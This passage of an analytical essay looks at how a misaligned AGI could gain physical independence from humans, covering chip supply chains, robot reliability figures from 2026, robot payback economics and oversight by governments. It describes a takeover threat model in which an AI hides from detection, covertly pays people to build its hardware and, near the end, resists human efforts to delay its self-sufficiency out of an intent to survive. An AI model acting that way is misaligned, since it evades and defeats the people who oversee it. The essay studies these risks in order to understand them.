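| Recognition and sensing (2) | Identifying objects, detecting touch, heat and chemicals | Mostly the people doing the physical work |
| Learning and adaptation (4) | Learning by trial and error, applying old skills to new problems | The AI's developer, or the AI itself |
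| Communication and cooperation (5) | Networks, coordination between agents, ethical judgement | Network companies, or the AI itself |

A misaligned AGI might already be good at most of the last two groups. It would have the most trouble with the first, which includes chipmaking. Heninger points out that each step of chipmaking has only a few key players. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and all three buy their most sophisticated printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company that has no commercial rival in making them.

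The AI might not have to copy this industry. One reader of the LessWrong version suggests that it could find a much simpler way to make its hardware. Today's chip factories have to compete on cost, so a system that could tolerate slow or wasteful production would have more methods to choose from. Nobody has shown that a simpler supply chain would work, and the AI would have to test it, which would again risk detection.

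Yamakawa concludes that complete independence would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this a lot. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from asking chatbots, in 2023, to rate the difficulty of each technology. Four rounds of questions gave broadly similar answers, with the work rated harder when people helped less. In the fifth, Google's Gemini rated independence easier *without* people, although it had agreed with the others in the previous round. Yamakawa also warns against trusting these predictions too much.

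The list of technologies is more useful than the dates. So is Yamakawa's observation that better computers speed up software research but don't speed up physical experiments in the same way. For example, an AI could become superhuman at planning a chip factory but would still have to wait for the concrete to set during construction.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Maintaining a data centre involves a lot of reaching into cramped machines and connecting cables. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assessed how well robots could do a similar task, connecting the cables inside a desktop computer's case. No robot had attempted the whole job, but robots had managed parts of it. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoid robots plugging connectors into battery packs at human speed, though those connectors were easy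 to reach.

Robots did best at simple tasks in places designed around them. Some warehouse robots picked up and moved goods with over 99% reliability. Most robots were three to ten times slower than people, which matters less if they can work 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. A repair robot would need a lot of this ability, since no one can know in advance what will break.

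Progress since then has been quick. On November 10, Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable of this kind. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, and their manufacturer said that performance fell only slightly when they moved to the real production line. The companies didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving.

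A success rate of 96% per step would be poor for a long repair. A robot with that rate would complete a 20-step repair only 44% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. The same rate is good for sorting brackets, because somebody can pick up the ones the robot drops.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that the models were improving quickly but mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly. They did much better when they supervised a separate controller that could already move the robot. So a misaligned AGI might not need to learn every movement from scratch, but it would need access to good robots and the software that runs them.

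Experts have been too pessimistic about robots before. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set a series of household challenges in September 2025, and robots were completing some of them within months. However, Rivière and Denain report that one company's robots averaged only about 52% reliability on these challenges, and that its robot seemed to have trained on the particular locks it opened with a key. The speed of progress is a good reason to distrust forecasts that capable robots are many years away, but robots this unreliable at household tasks are still very far from being able to run a chip factory.

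### How quickly robots could replace people

The case for a fast change is mostly economic. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour. A robot four times slower than a person would need 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Most businesses would still welcome that payback time, so robots wouldn't have to match human speed for companies to want millions of them.

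Companies would also need time to build enough robots. Suppose that 100,000 robots good enough to do the work already exist and that an independent AI economy would need ten million. Their number would have to double between six and seven times. That would take more than six years if it doubled every year, or about 20 months if robots helped to build robot factories and the number doubled every three months. Both figures leave out the time needed to develop the robots, and a shortage of one part or material could delay production.

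People who doubt a fast takeover expect that replacing human labour would take months or years, even with a very capable AI in charge. An AI could design a better machine in an afternoon, but someone would still have to mine the metal, make the parts and ship them. Their estimate seems right for an economy like today's, though a radically simpler way to make computers could shorten the time.

An AI also doesn't need robots for physical work, because it can pay people to do it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, describes AI directing human workers at first and robots doing the work later. Heninger is probably right that an AI would struggle to persuade every engineer it needs to join its cause. But few chip engineers do their jobs because they believe in their customers' causes. They work for pay, and most never learn what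 their chips are for.

People would work for a hidden system for wages, as they do for any other business. Once it was discovered, governments could ban trade with it and block its payments, and many workers would quit if they understood whom they were helping. Others might stay because they needed the money, thought the danger was exaggerated or relied on what the system produced. A broad refusal to maintain the system would be harder to organise than a strike at one company, because it would have to hold in every country that could supply what the system needed.

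Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power, and warns that an AI intent on survival might resist. Delay would be expensive for companies that wanted robots, but it wouldn't require knowing what any AI was secretly pursuing. Governments can count robots, inspect factories and check whether a chip plant still needs its engineers, so they could notice when AI stopped depending on human upkeep even if every audit of its aims had failed.
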